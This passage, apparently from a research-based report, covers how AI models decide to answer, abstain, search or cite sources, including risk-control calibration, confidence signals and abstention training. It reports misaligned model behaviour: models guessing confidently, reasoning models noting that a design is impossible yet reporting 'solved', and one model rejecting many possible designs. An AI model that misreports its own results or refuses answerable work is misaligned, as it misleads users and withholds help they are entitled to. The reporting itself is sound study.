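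Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. To compute the score for each question, they sampled ten responses and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. They split the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows average results on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, using the Clopper–Pearson bound.

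| Target risk | Llama-3.1-8B: answered | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: answered | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 39.0% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 9.0% | 83.3% | 9.1% |
| 15% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% | 12.5% |

The two models have similar error rates when they answer everything, but at the 5% target Llama can answer nearly twice as many questions, probably because its uncertainty score better separates right answers from wrong ones. A designer comparing models for a cautious product should therefore look at the whole risk–coverage curve, not only overall accuracy.

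The "wrong" columns depend on an automatic check, which counted a response as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer. The bound applies to the responses this check counted as wrong, so if the check makes mistakes, the bound may not hold for the responses that are actually wrong.

For some models, the method rarely found an acceptable cut-off. On the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B had none at the 5% target in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, its average error rate on the test questions was 5.5%, above the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that the method will rarely choose a cut-off whose true risk is too high. Finding no cut-off counts as success. But when few splits pass, those that do are more likely to have passed by luck, so a designer who keeps collecting new calibration sets until one passes should not trust the result.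 The experiments were also less strict than the proof for a fixed list of cut-offs, because Dong and Shinnou gave each cut-off the full allowance for failure instead of dividing it among them.

Some methods use a much smaller margin. One published rule in effect adds a single imaginary error to the count and chooses the loosest cut-off at which (k + 1)/n is within the target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case with 25 calibration questions and a 20% target where this rule gives a true selective risk of 20.8%. This happens because the error rate can dip by chance as the cut-off loosens, as it does in the ten-question table, and a search for the loosest passing cut-off tends to find those dips.

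Wang and colleagues' own method starts from a cut-off shown to be safe on separate data and loosens it by a limited amount. This can leave many questions unanswered unnecessarily. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B could answer nearly everything with an error rate of 16%, within the 20% target, yet in the main experiment their less conservative version answered only 77.5%. Starting from a looser safe cut-off raised this to almost 100%, so much of the loss came from the starting point. On TriviaQA, where the smaller Qwen2.5-7B makes many more errors, the method answered 0.4% of questions, while the rule it was meant to correct answered 34.7% with an error rate of 19.9%. An overshoot of 0.8 points in a constructed example is a good reason to check what a calibration tool guarantees, but it would seldom justify giving up that many answers.

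### When live questions differ

All these guarantees assume the live questions come from the same mix as the calibration set. Suppose half of the answered calibration questions are easy, with a 2% error rate, and half are hard, with a 16% error rate. The selective risk is 9%, which meets a 10% target. If hard questions later make up 80% of what the system answers, the risk rises to 13.2%, even though the model and the cut-off have not changed.

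Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this effect on multiple-choice questions. When they changed the mix of question groups, a standard calibrated cut-off failed to keep risk within the limit in up to 47% of trials. Even when the mix stays the same, the average can hide a higher error rate for some users. In the example above, people who ask hard questions get a wrong answer 16% of the time, while the operator reports 9%.

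Salem and colleagues' solution is to set a separate cut-off for each group of questions, such as a topic or difficulty level, and to fall back on a broader group when the narrower one can't support an answer. With two of their three models, this removed all the violations of the limit they could detect on a set of science questions, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, these models either answered nothing or, in one case, still went slightly over the limit. Each group also needs enough calibration questions of its own. The study left out groups with fewer than 30, close to the minimum of 29 for a 10% target. An assistant also has to guess which group a request belongs to.

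*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found a smaller effect. It tested an abstention rule with a 10% risk limit in nine settings that differed from the calibration data, running 27 tests on each of two models. The risk exceeded the limit in five tests with one model and three with the other, although it averaged only 6.4% and 4.8%. Even without any change in the data, the rule allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, so two or three violations in 27 tests would not be surprising, and five is only weak evidence that the change made violations more likely.

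The requests an assistant receives change all the time, as news breaks, products change and users learn what the assistant can do. The system can change too. Salem and colleagues treated rewording the prompt as another kind of shift, and found that they had to recalibrate to restore the guarantee. An operator who edits the system prompt or replaces the model should therefore assume that the old cut-off no longer holds, and check it against a fresh sample of live requests.

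### Where the values come from

The hardest part of using the three-choice formula is finding a, L and v. The value of a correct running time and the harm from a wrong dose have no natural unit. People may find ratios easier to judge, such as how many right answers would make up for one wrong one.

Rough values are often enough. In the medical case, if L is anywhere from 4 to 19, the threshold stays between 0.94 and 0.985. A system that is 80% sure should defer or hand off across that range, and one that is 99.5% sure should answer. The exact value matters only when the system's confidence falls between those two thresholds, and only if that confidence is accurate enough to distinguish 94% from 98%.

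A small error in v can matter more than the change in the threshold suggests. If the source in the medical case is worth 0.85 instead of 0.7, the threshold rises only from 0.97 to 0.985, but the acceptable chance of error halves, from 3% to 1.5%. When the source is nearly as good as a right answer, answering gains little, so even a small risk is hard to justify.

A link under the answer may reduce the loss, because some users will check it before they act, but the effect is small unless many do. If a fifth of users check and avoid all harm from a wrong answer, L in the medical case falls from 9 to 7.2 and the threshold falls from 0.97 to about 0.963.

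The threshold also depends on the user. A nurse who asks for the normal range of a blood test might notice an absurd figure, while a worried patient might not, so L is lower for the nurse. Someone who uses a screen reader may find a cluttered page slow to search, which lowers v, the value of the source to them. If v for a casual fact falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.65.

A single threshold can serve a minority of users badly. Suppose the loss from a wrong answer is 1 for 90% of users and 20 for the rest, with a at 1 and v at 0.6. The average loss is 2.9, which gives a threshold of about 0.90, but the threshold for the 10% who would lose more should be about 0.98. When the system's confidence is between 90% and 98%, it will answer these users when it should have sent them elsewhere. The single threshold gives the best total for all users only if the system can't tell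 them apart. If it can, by asking for a child's weight or noticing that the user mentions an allergy, it should use different thresholds.

The formula as written also counts only what happens to the user. If an assistant wrongly says that a restaurant has closed, the user eats somewhere else and may never know, but the restaurant loses a customer. A false statement about a named person can hurt that person far more than the user. The designer can add these harms to L. If the restaurant's loss raises L from 1 to 3 in the casual case, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

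Publishers also have a stake in the choice, since a user who reads only the answer doesn't visit the page that supplied it. A designer who thinks this matters could increase v to account for the visit. The operator could also add its own advertising income to a, which would lower the threshold and produce more answers. The arithmetic would be correct in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the final threshold can't tell whose interests it reflects.

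## Estimating whether the answer will be right

The formula for answering needs p, the probability that the answer is right. Designers can't observe p directly, so they have to estimate it from the probabilities the model gives its own words, the agreement among repeated answers, the confidence the model states when asked, or the output of a second program that looks for errors.

A useful estimate is well calibrated and ranks right answers above wrong ones. Ranking matters more, because a designer can use a calibration set to correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but no cut-off helps if the wrong answers get the highest scores. Researchers often measure ranking by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores.

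### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. The simplest confidence score is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens it picked:

(1/n) × Σ ln P(token)

where n is the number of tokens in the reply. This costs almost nothing, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway.

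Averaging the log probabilities of a reply's tokens can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a reply about a film has twenty tokens, and the model gives nineteen of them a probability of 99% but gives the running time only 30%. The average is 93% when converted back to a probability. Using the lowest token probability instead avoids this problem, but an unusual, harmless word can make a good answer look doubtful.

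The lowest token probability in an answer can work well as a signal of whether the model can solve a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used several signals to predict which maths problems a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to "can solve" and "can't solve" and has a maximum of 1. The lowest token probability from a single answer scored 0.76. Two methods that needed five answers per problem scored 0.75 and 0.78.

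Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model may split its probability between "102 minutes" and "1 hour 42 minutes", so each looks doubtful even though they mean the same thing. One remedy, known as P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability it assigns to the word "True".

Later training can make these numbers less trustworthy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well, then made its calibration worse.

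### Agreement among repeated answers

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to reply only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A system can use this kind of scatter as a warning by asking itself the same question several times. Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count, and then calculates

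−Σ q ln q

where q is each group's share of the answers. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. An eight-to-two split gives 0.50 and an even split gives 0.69.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with average token probability on three fairly small models and three sets of factual questions. They used each signal to withhold the same number of answers. Of the withheld answers, 59% were wrong with token probability and 85% with semantic entropy, so using token probability, which takes less compute, meant withholding far more correct answers.

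Agreement between sampled answers doesn't show that they are right if the model makes the same kind of mistake every time. In ten trials by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 always said there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. If nine of the ten answers had been two, the system would have looked confident. Disagreement can also be harmless, because ten samples might name ten good restaurants when someone asks for one. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one.

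### Stated confidence

A designer can ask any chatbot how sure it is, but studies disagree about how well the reply predicts whether the answer is right. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), models from four open families stated higher confidence in things they had made up than in correct answers. The AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance, so it would have been more accurate to treat lower confidence as the sign of a correct answer.

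*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a less extreme problem. The models it tested were usually less confident when they were wrong, but often still highly confident. One DeepSeek set-up had nearly the same average confidence for right and wrong answers.

The ranking was much better in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which checked single claims in biographies written by a model and found an AUC of 0.88. But confidence was still too high for false claims, averaging 0.83, compared with 0.92 for true ones. An assistant that applied the 0.80 threshold for a casual fact without adjusting these numbers would have stated the typical false claim. The sample contained only five false claims, too few to estimate how common this is.

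The same work shows how grading errors can make a model look overconfident. The automatic check marked "Hazell" wrong because the answer key listed "James Hazell", and the key had the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet. A designer who sees many confident errors should read some of them before concluding that the model is overconfident.

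These results come from different models, questions and prompts, so they don't settle whether stated confidence works in general. They are a good reason to test it on the product's own questions before using it.

### Probes and verifiers

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. To train one, a designer collects answers, labels each as right or wrong, and fits the classifier to predict the label. Once trained, the probe adds very little computation to each reply.

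A probe is specific to the model it was fitted on, so an operator who changes the model should expect to refit the probe. Zhang and colleagues found that further training Llama-3.1-8B to give more correct answers often made token probabilities and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe held up better because they refitted it after the training.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* that probes can also fail when live questions look different from the training questions, and that nobody can collect examples of every way a user might ask an impossible question. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that hides their internal states, so most companies that rent these models cannot use probes.

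A verifier is a separate model that reads the question and the reply, sometimes with the source pages, and estimates whether the reply is right. It doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the reply. It can catch arithmetic errors and claims that the cited page contradicts. But two models trained on much the same text may have learned the same falsehood, in which case the verifier will rate the wrong reply as right with high confidence.

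### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A good estimate of p, the probability that an answer is right, doesn't help if the model answers however low p is. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way researchers grade models encourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score.

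In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train and choose models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

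Multiplying through by 1 − t turns the left-hand side into p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The model should therefore answer when p is greater than t and abstain when it is lower. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3, and 90% means 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to use this scoring. They think adding a few tests for made-up answers would do little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

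Grading is probably only part of the explanation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses it alongside two others. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a simple system could answer from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible, since a system can avoid false statements without knowing every answer. The second explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that pressure to agree.

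The exam's scoring also doesn't carry over directly to an assistant, because "I don't know" is worth 0 in the exam, while an assistant that declines can offer a link. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the exam's break-even point is 75% confidence. If a link is worth 0.6 to the user, the break-even point rises to 90%. A model that had learned the exam perfectly would still answer too often, unless the operator set its confidence target to account for the link.

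Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out hedging and clarifying questions. It also relies on models responding to the stated penalty, and other researchers have since tested whether they do.

### Whether models act on their doubts

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models in the prompt how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, while a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 99% sure.

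The models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, went on answering almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, and explicitly telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the break-even threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the model decide. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models they list. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

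However, all ten scores were still below zero, the score a program would get by abstaining every time. The models' stated confidence was much too high and differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points. The outside rule made better use of that confidence but couldn't make it accurate.

Some questions have no definite answer, and models handle those badly too. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including some questions that rested on a false premise or left out a needed fact. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it.

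Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often each model abstained when it should have. This ranged from nearly always, on a set of questions with famously unknown answers, to almost never, on a medical set with missing patient details. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better than small ones. An automated judge decided whether each reply counted as an abstention, and its decisions matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

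Training two models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. They abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, though they solved more problems. The researchers could see where the change happened in one family of models, Tülu 3, because it had public versions from each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then dropped after the stage that rewarded correct answers. This is what we would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right, although it is only one family.

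The reasoning text often mentioned that something was missing, but the model answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally recognise that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. To use these warnings, Xie and colleagues compiled 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine" and built a system that stops the model when the phrases appear much more often than on ordinary problems. But some models express doubt out of habit. Kirichenko and colleagues got more false alarms when they included the reasoning text in their assessment, especially for a model trained to write "Wait" and check itself.

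The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested 12 much newer ones for *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026). Their prompts described steel beams and spinning discs, some loaded or spun beyond the point of collapse, and asked for engineering quantities and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones.

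Other recent models did badly. Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, even though it accurately calculated the limit for a beam or disc in all ten separate questions that asked only for that. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about as bad. Yang and Wang looked at 74 impossible designs that these three models had accepted. In 27 cases, all from the two Opus models, the reply stated or showed that the design went past the limit but still reported "solved".

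The beam test was a little unfair because it didn't state one assumption about the supports, and most of the impossible beams are possible under a different assumption. But six were impossible either way, and Opus 5 rejected only one of those.

Asking a narrower question helped a great deal. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design in a new set and none of the possible ones. The same models had accepted some of these impossible designs when asked for a full answer. An assistant's designer could add a separate call that asks "Can this question be answered from what the user has said?" before the model starts writing. This may not work as well for questions about dogs and prednisone as it does for beams, so it would need its own test.

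These newer models also seem to respond to confidence targets, at least here. Opus 5 accepted 9 of the 18 impossible discs and Opus 4.8 accepted 13 when the prompt gave no target, but neither accepted any when it did. However, a cautious model can reject too many designs. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, but also 18 of the 38 possible designs.

### Making abstention adjustable

An operator may want different levels of caution for film trivia and blood tests. Training a separate model for each would be expensive, so several groups have looked for ways to adjust how cautious a single model is.

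He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model with Kalai and colleagues' penalty and put the target in the prompt. Others had tried this and found that the model ignored the target. The paper traces the failure to how the usual training method rescales scores. The method has the model try each question several times, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, the right ones end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty.

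They removed the division. Very large penalties then dominated the training, so they also scaled down all the scores at high targets, gently at first and more strongly later. This scaling doesn't move the break-even point, because it multiplies every score for a given target by the same positive number.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about nine points short of the 90% target. Raising the number in the prompt makes the model more cautious, but an operator still has to measure the accuracy at each setting.

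Zhang and colleagues prefer to decide outside the model whether it should answer. They studied TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. When they retrained the model with abstention worth half a point more or half a point less, the share of questions answered changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. They also found that TruthRL beat an outside threshold mainly by giving more correct answers, and that it was no better than semantic entropy at picking which answers to withhold.

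Their alternative is to train the model only to be accurate, then withhold answers whose confidence falls below an adjustable cut-off. With a probe as the confidence signal, this made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons at the same coverage, while TruthRL made fewer in the other ten. The average advantage was small, at 1.5 points. The stronger argument for a cut-off outside the model is that the operator can change it almost instantly.

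Very little training can make a model more cautious. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used a single maths problem about a payphone call, with the opening rate left out. They made a frozen copy of the model, told the copy to abstain if a question was unanswerable, and trained the original to match the copy without being given the instruction. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47.0%. Giving the model the instruction with each question, instead of training it, achieved 74.8%.

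After training, the model wrongly abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The choice of training problem also mattered, so a designer who used a different one might get a smaller gain. Li and Gu proposed a score for picking good training examples, but the payphone problem ranked only 541st out of 599 on that score and still beat the top two. The method trains the model to detect missing information, which won't help much when a question is clear and the model has the fact wrong.

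Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained models to decide, before writing an answer, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's macro F1 for this choice on maths problems rose from 0.51 to 0.80, and it still solved problems as well as before. When they trained it on the labels alone instead, it kept only 13% of its original maths performance.

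But their definition of "can solve" was generous, because a maths problem counted if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. A user normally sees one attempt, so an assistant built on these labels could try to answer many problems it would usually get wrong, instead of handing them off. A stricter definition would suit such an assistant better.

Most of these methods need access to the model's weights. A company that rents a model can still prompt it to rate its confidence, or compare its answers when the same question is repeated, and apply its own cut-off to the result.

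### Deciding whether to search

A system with a low p can also try to raise it by searching the web. If a search would raise the chance of a right answer from p to p′, it adds

(p′ − p) × (a + L)

to the expected value of answering, where a is the value of a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. The search is worthwhile if this is more than the cost of the extra wait and computing. For a casual fact, with a and L both at 1, a ten-point improvement is worth 0.2. For a medical reference value, with L at 9, it is worth 1.

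Amani and colleagues provide the best evidence on how assistants make this decision in practice. Their data include 171,264 conversations from donated chat histories. In the ChatGPT conversations, travel questions triggered searches more often than health questions did. The lower rate for health isn't obviously right, because mistakes about health can do more harm, even though medical facts change more slowly than flight times. The donors came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and may not be typical users.

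For each model, the researchers also took the prompts it had chosen to search for from the shared 1,000 and reran them with search switched off. The table gives the automated judge's scores out of 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy: search on / off | Completeness: on / off | Relevance: on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 14% | 3.50 / 2.81 | 3.52 / 2.56 | 4.06 / 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 58% | 3.13 / 2.50 | 3.50 / 2.91 | 3.74 / 3.48 |
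| Grok-4.3 | 77% | 3.81 / 3.30 | 4.13 / 3.57 | 4.24 / 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 3.29 / 3.41 | 3.47 / 3.30 | 3.72 / 3.85 |

Search clearly helped three of the four models. Claude's replies became slightly more complete but slightly less accurate and less relevant. GPT-5.3-chat gained the most, perhaps partly because it searched only when it needed to, but DeepSeek gained almost as much accuracy while searching four times as often. Each model chose its own prompts, so we can't tell from the rows whose search is best.

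In Amani and colleagues' study, replies scored higher when the models chose not to search, averaging 3.97 for accuracy for GPT-5.3-chat and 4.36 for Claude. They also conclude from this that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, but those prompts may have been easier. Checking whether the models were right to skip the search would require forcing a search on the same prompts and seeing whether the replies improved.

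The judge's scores are another reason for caution. The judge had 67% agreement with people on accuracy, and it came within one point of the middle human rating in 73% of cases for completeness and 77% for relevance. Any two of the three human raters came that close to each other at least 83% of the time. Being within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. The small drop in Claude's accuracy is statistically significant, but the test doesn't account for errors in the judge's scores.

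When the researchers swapped search instructions between OpenAI models, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. But they swapped only the passages about search and tested only the first message of each conversation, so the results might differ if the full system prompt were swapped or the chat were long.

How much a search helps also depends on what it finds, and two assistants that both decide to search can end up with very different evidence. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt and DeepSeek's about 14. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in ChatGPT's results but absent from Claude's.

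A search can also find nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess in that case, so a model with web access can make things up for the same reason as one without it. The system should estimate p again after the search, using what it found, and decline to answer if p is still too low.

A successful search doesn't settle whether the assistant should answer. It can raise p close to 1 for a paragraph about Instagram, but a user who typed "instagram" will still want the link. The search can also make pointing to a source more useful, because the assistant now has a particular page to offer. Before searching for a children's medicine, an assistant could only tell the parent to check the label. Afterwards it may be able to send the parent to the official label, with the dosing chart and warnings on the same page.

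## Judging when a source serves the user better than a summary

For some requests, a web page is worth more to the user than even an accurate summary of it, so v in the formula for answering is high. A designer can recognise many of these requests from their wording and the search results, before the assistant writes anything.

### Exact wording and authority

A tenant who asks whether they can keep a dog needs the wording of their lease. In a summary, "No pets without the landlord's written consent" can easily become "pets aren't allowed" or lose the word "written". Either change could lead the tenant to lose the dog or the flat. The assistant should quote the clause and link to the full lease, where the tenant can also see how its terms are defined.

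Some pages also have an authority that no assistant has, because they set a rule instead of reporting it. For example, an airline's fare policy determines what its staff will refund. If a summary differs from the policy, the user can't expect a refund based on the summary.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada didn't pay the refund.

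Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's words and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected both arguments. He called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and saw no reason customers should check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

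Rivers did not accept that the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, but Air Canada's staff still followed the page, and Moffatt had to bring a legal claim and wait fifteen months to recover the difference. A traveller who relied on another company's assistant, such as ChatGPT, would probably be even worse off, because Rivers reasoned that Air Canada is responsible for its own website.

The airline also claimed that its tariff, the contract terms for its fares, protected it, but it described those terms without providing a copy. Rivers rejected the argument, and wouldn't accept a description in place of the contract.

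### Facts that change and sources that disagree

A written answer describes the world as it was when the system last read about it. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a man in Toronto who saw a news story about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of the death, even though a Daily Mail headline about it appeared just underneath.

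Web search doesn't fully solve this. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI gave six language models search tools and asked them questions about the news. The models were weakest at finding the relevant reports. For an election count, the assistant should link to a page that somebody keeps updating, because a link to last week's article would be no more current than a summary of it.

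A summary that gives only one answer when sources disagree hides the disagreement. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 when asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the next day. Of the three pages the overview linked to, one had no opening date, one was vague, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years.

Sending the user to those three pages would not have helped much either. The best response was probably to give 1986, mention the conflict and link to the Gleaner. Pointing to sources makes more sense when the user has to judge the disagreement. Two surgeons may give different advice about a knee operation because they weigh pain and recovery time differently, and a patient who reads both can decide whose priorities are closer to their own.

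### Learning and exploring

A summary can also save people work that would have taught them something. Melumad and Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 people (abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). They argue that people learn more deeply from a list of links than from a summary, even when the core facts are the same, because they have to find the information and put it together themselves.

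Participants looked up a topic and then wrote advice about it. In Melumad's own account, quoted in Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, people who had used a language model put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from found the language model users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy than that of web search users, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

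PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. They therefore had little reason to ask the chatbot follow-up questions, whereas someone learning to care for a sick parent might ask dozens.

Newer studies have mixed results. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) had 194 people research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot. Afterwards, the search group came up with an average of 2.58 new arguments and scored 2.85 out of 4 for reasoning, compared with 2.77 and 2.82 for the chatbot group. Neither difference was significant, although the chatbot group had spent about 45% longer on the task. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one.

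In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who learned with ChatGPT did worse on a knowledge test than people who used Google, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.069). *Althea* (2026) found a much larger difference when people judged whether claims were true. In a later test, those who had searched for themselves got 77.1% right, compared with about 58% for two groups that had used a chatbot and 49.3% for a control group.

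Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen tested people straight after using the tool, when a chatbot user could still remember the summary. In *Althea*, the gap appeared in the later test. The tasks differ too much to be sure, but the evidence is good enough for an assistant to treat "help me understand this for my exam" differently from "what year was this". For the exam request, it should give a short introduction and a few good pages to read.

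Another problem is that people who are exploring don't yet know what to ask for. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to pick a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. One group had ordinary filters and a keyword box, another had only a chat window, and a third had filters and chat side by side. To measure how much people valued the event they picked, the researchers had them choose between tickets and various amounts of cash, and one person in 20 received what they had chosen.

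| Interface | Average value of chosen event | Search time | Satisfaction with event (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $27.93 | 2.75 minutes | 5.88 |
| Chat | $24.97 | 3.57 minutes | 5.32 |
| Both | $30.44 | 2.91 minutes | 6.04 |

In the full sample, the difference in value between chat and filters could be due to chance. The difference was large among people with no particular event in mind. Those with only chat valued their choice $15.89 less than those with only filters, and $21.14 less than those with both. People looking for a specific event did equally well with chat, filters or both.

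Allu and Kagan found two likely reasons. Without a menu, people asked for kinds of events that the catalogue didn't have, or searched too narrowly. People also put their effort into writing prompts, then tended to pick something near the top of the list. Newer models didn't help, but they could make little difference in this experiment because it changed only the model that wrote the reply and kept the same system for finding events.

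One weakness of the study is that people described their intent after searching, so a frustrating chat could have affected what they said. The chat window also returned lists of events, so the study is more about browsing than summaries. Still, a useful lesson for an assistant is that someone who asks for "something fun this Friday" should be able to see what kinds of things are on, and a link to a good listings page shows that better than three suggestions in a paragraph.

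### Original work and first-hand experience

Sometimes the user wants to read the page for its own sake. Someone trying to find a poem they half remember wants to read the poem itself. A hiker choosing boots may want to read a review by somebody who wore them for a year, with details of how they leaked in the second winter and what sort of ground the reviewer walks on. A summary such as "Reviewers praise the comfort, but some report leaks" leaves out the details the hiker needs to judge whether the complaint applies to them.

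Elizabeth Reid, who runs Search at Google, made a similar distinction in an interview transcribed in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026). She said a page that exists only to tell people the time zone in Japan is "just not that useful" now. Fashion blogs are different for people who used to spend an hour a week on them, because those readers want other people's opinions and a community. In her account, the people who ask AI for fashion advice mostly never spent time on fashion and just don't want to look stupid.

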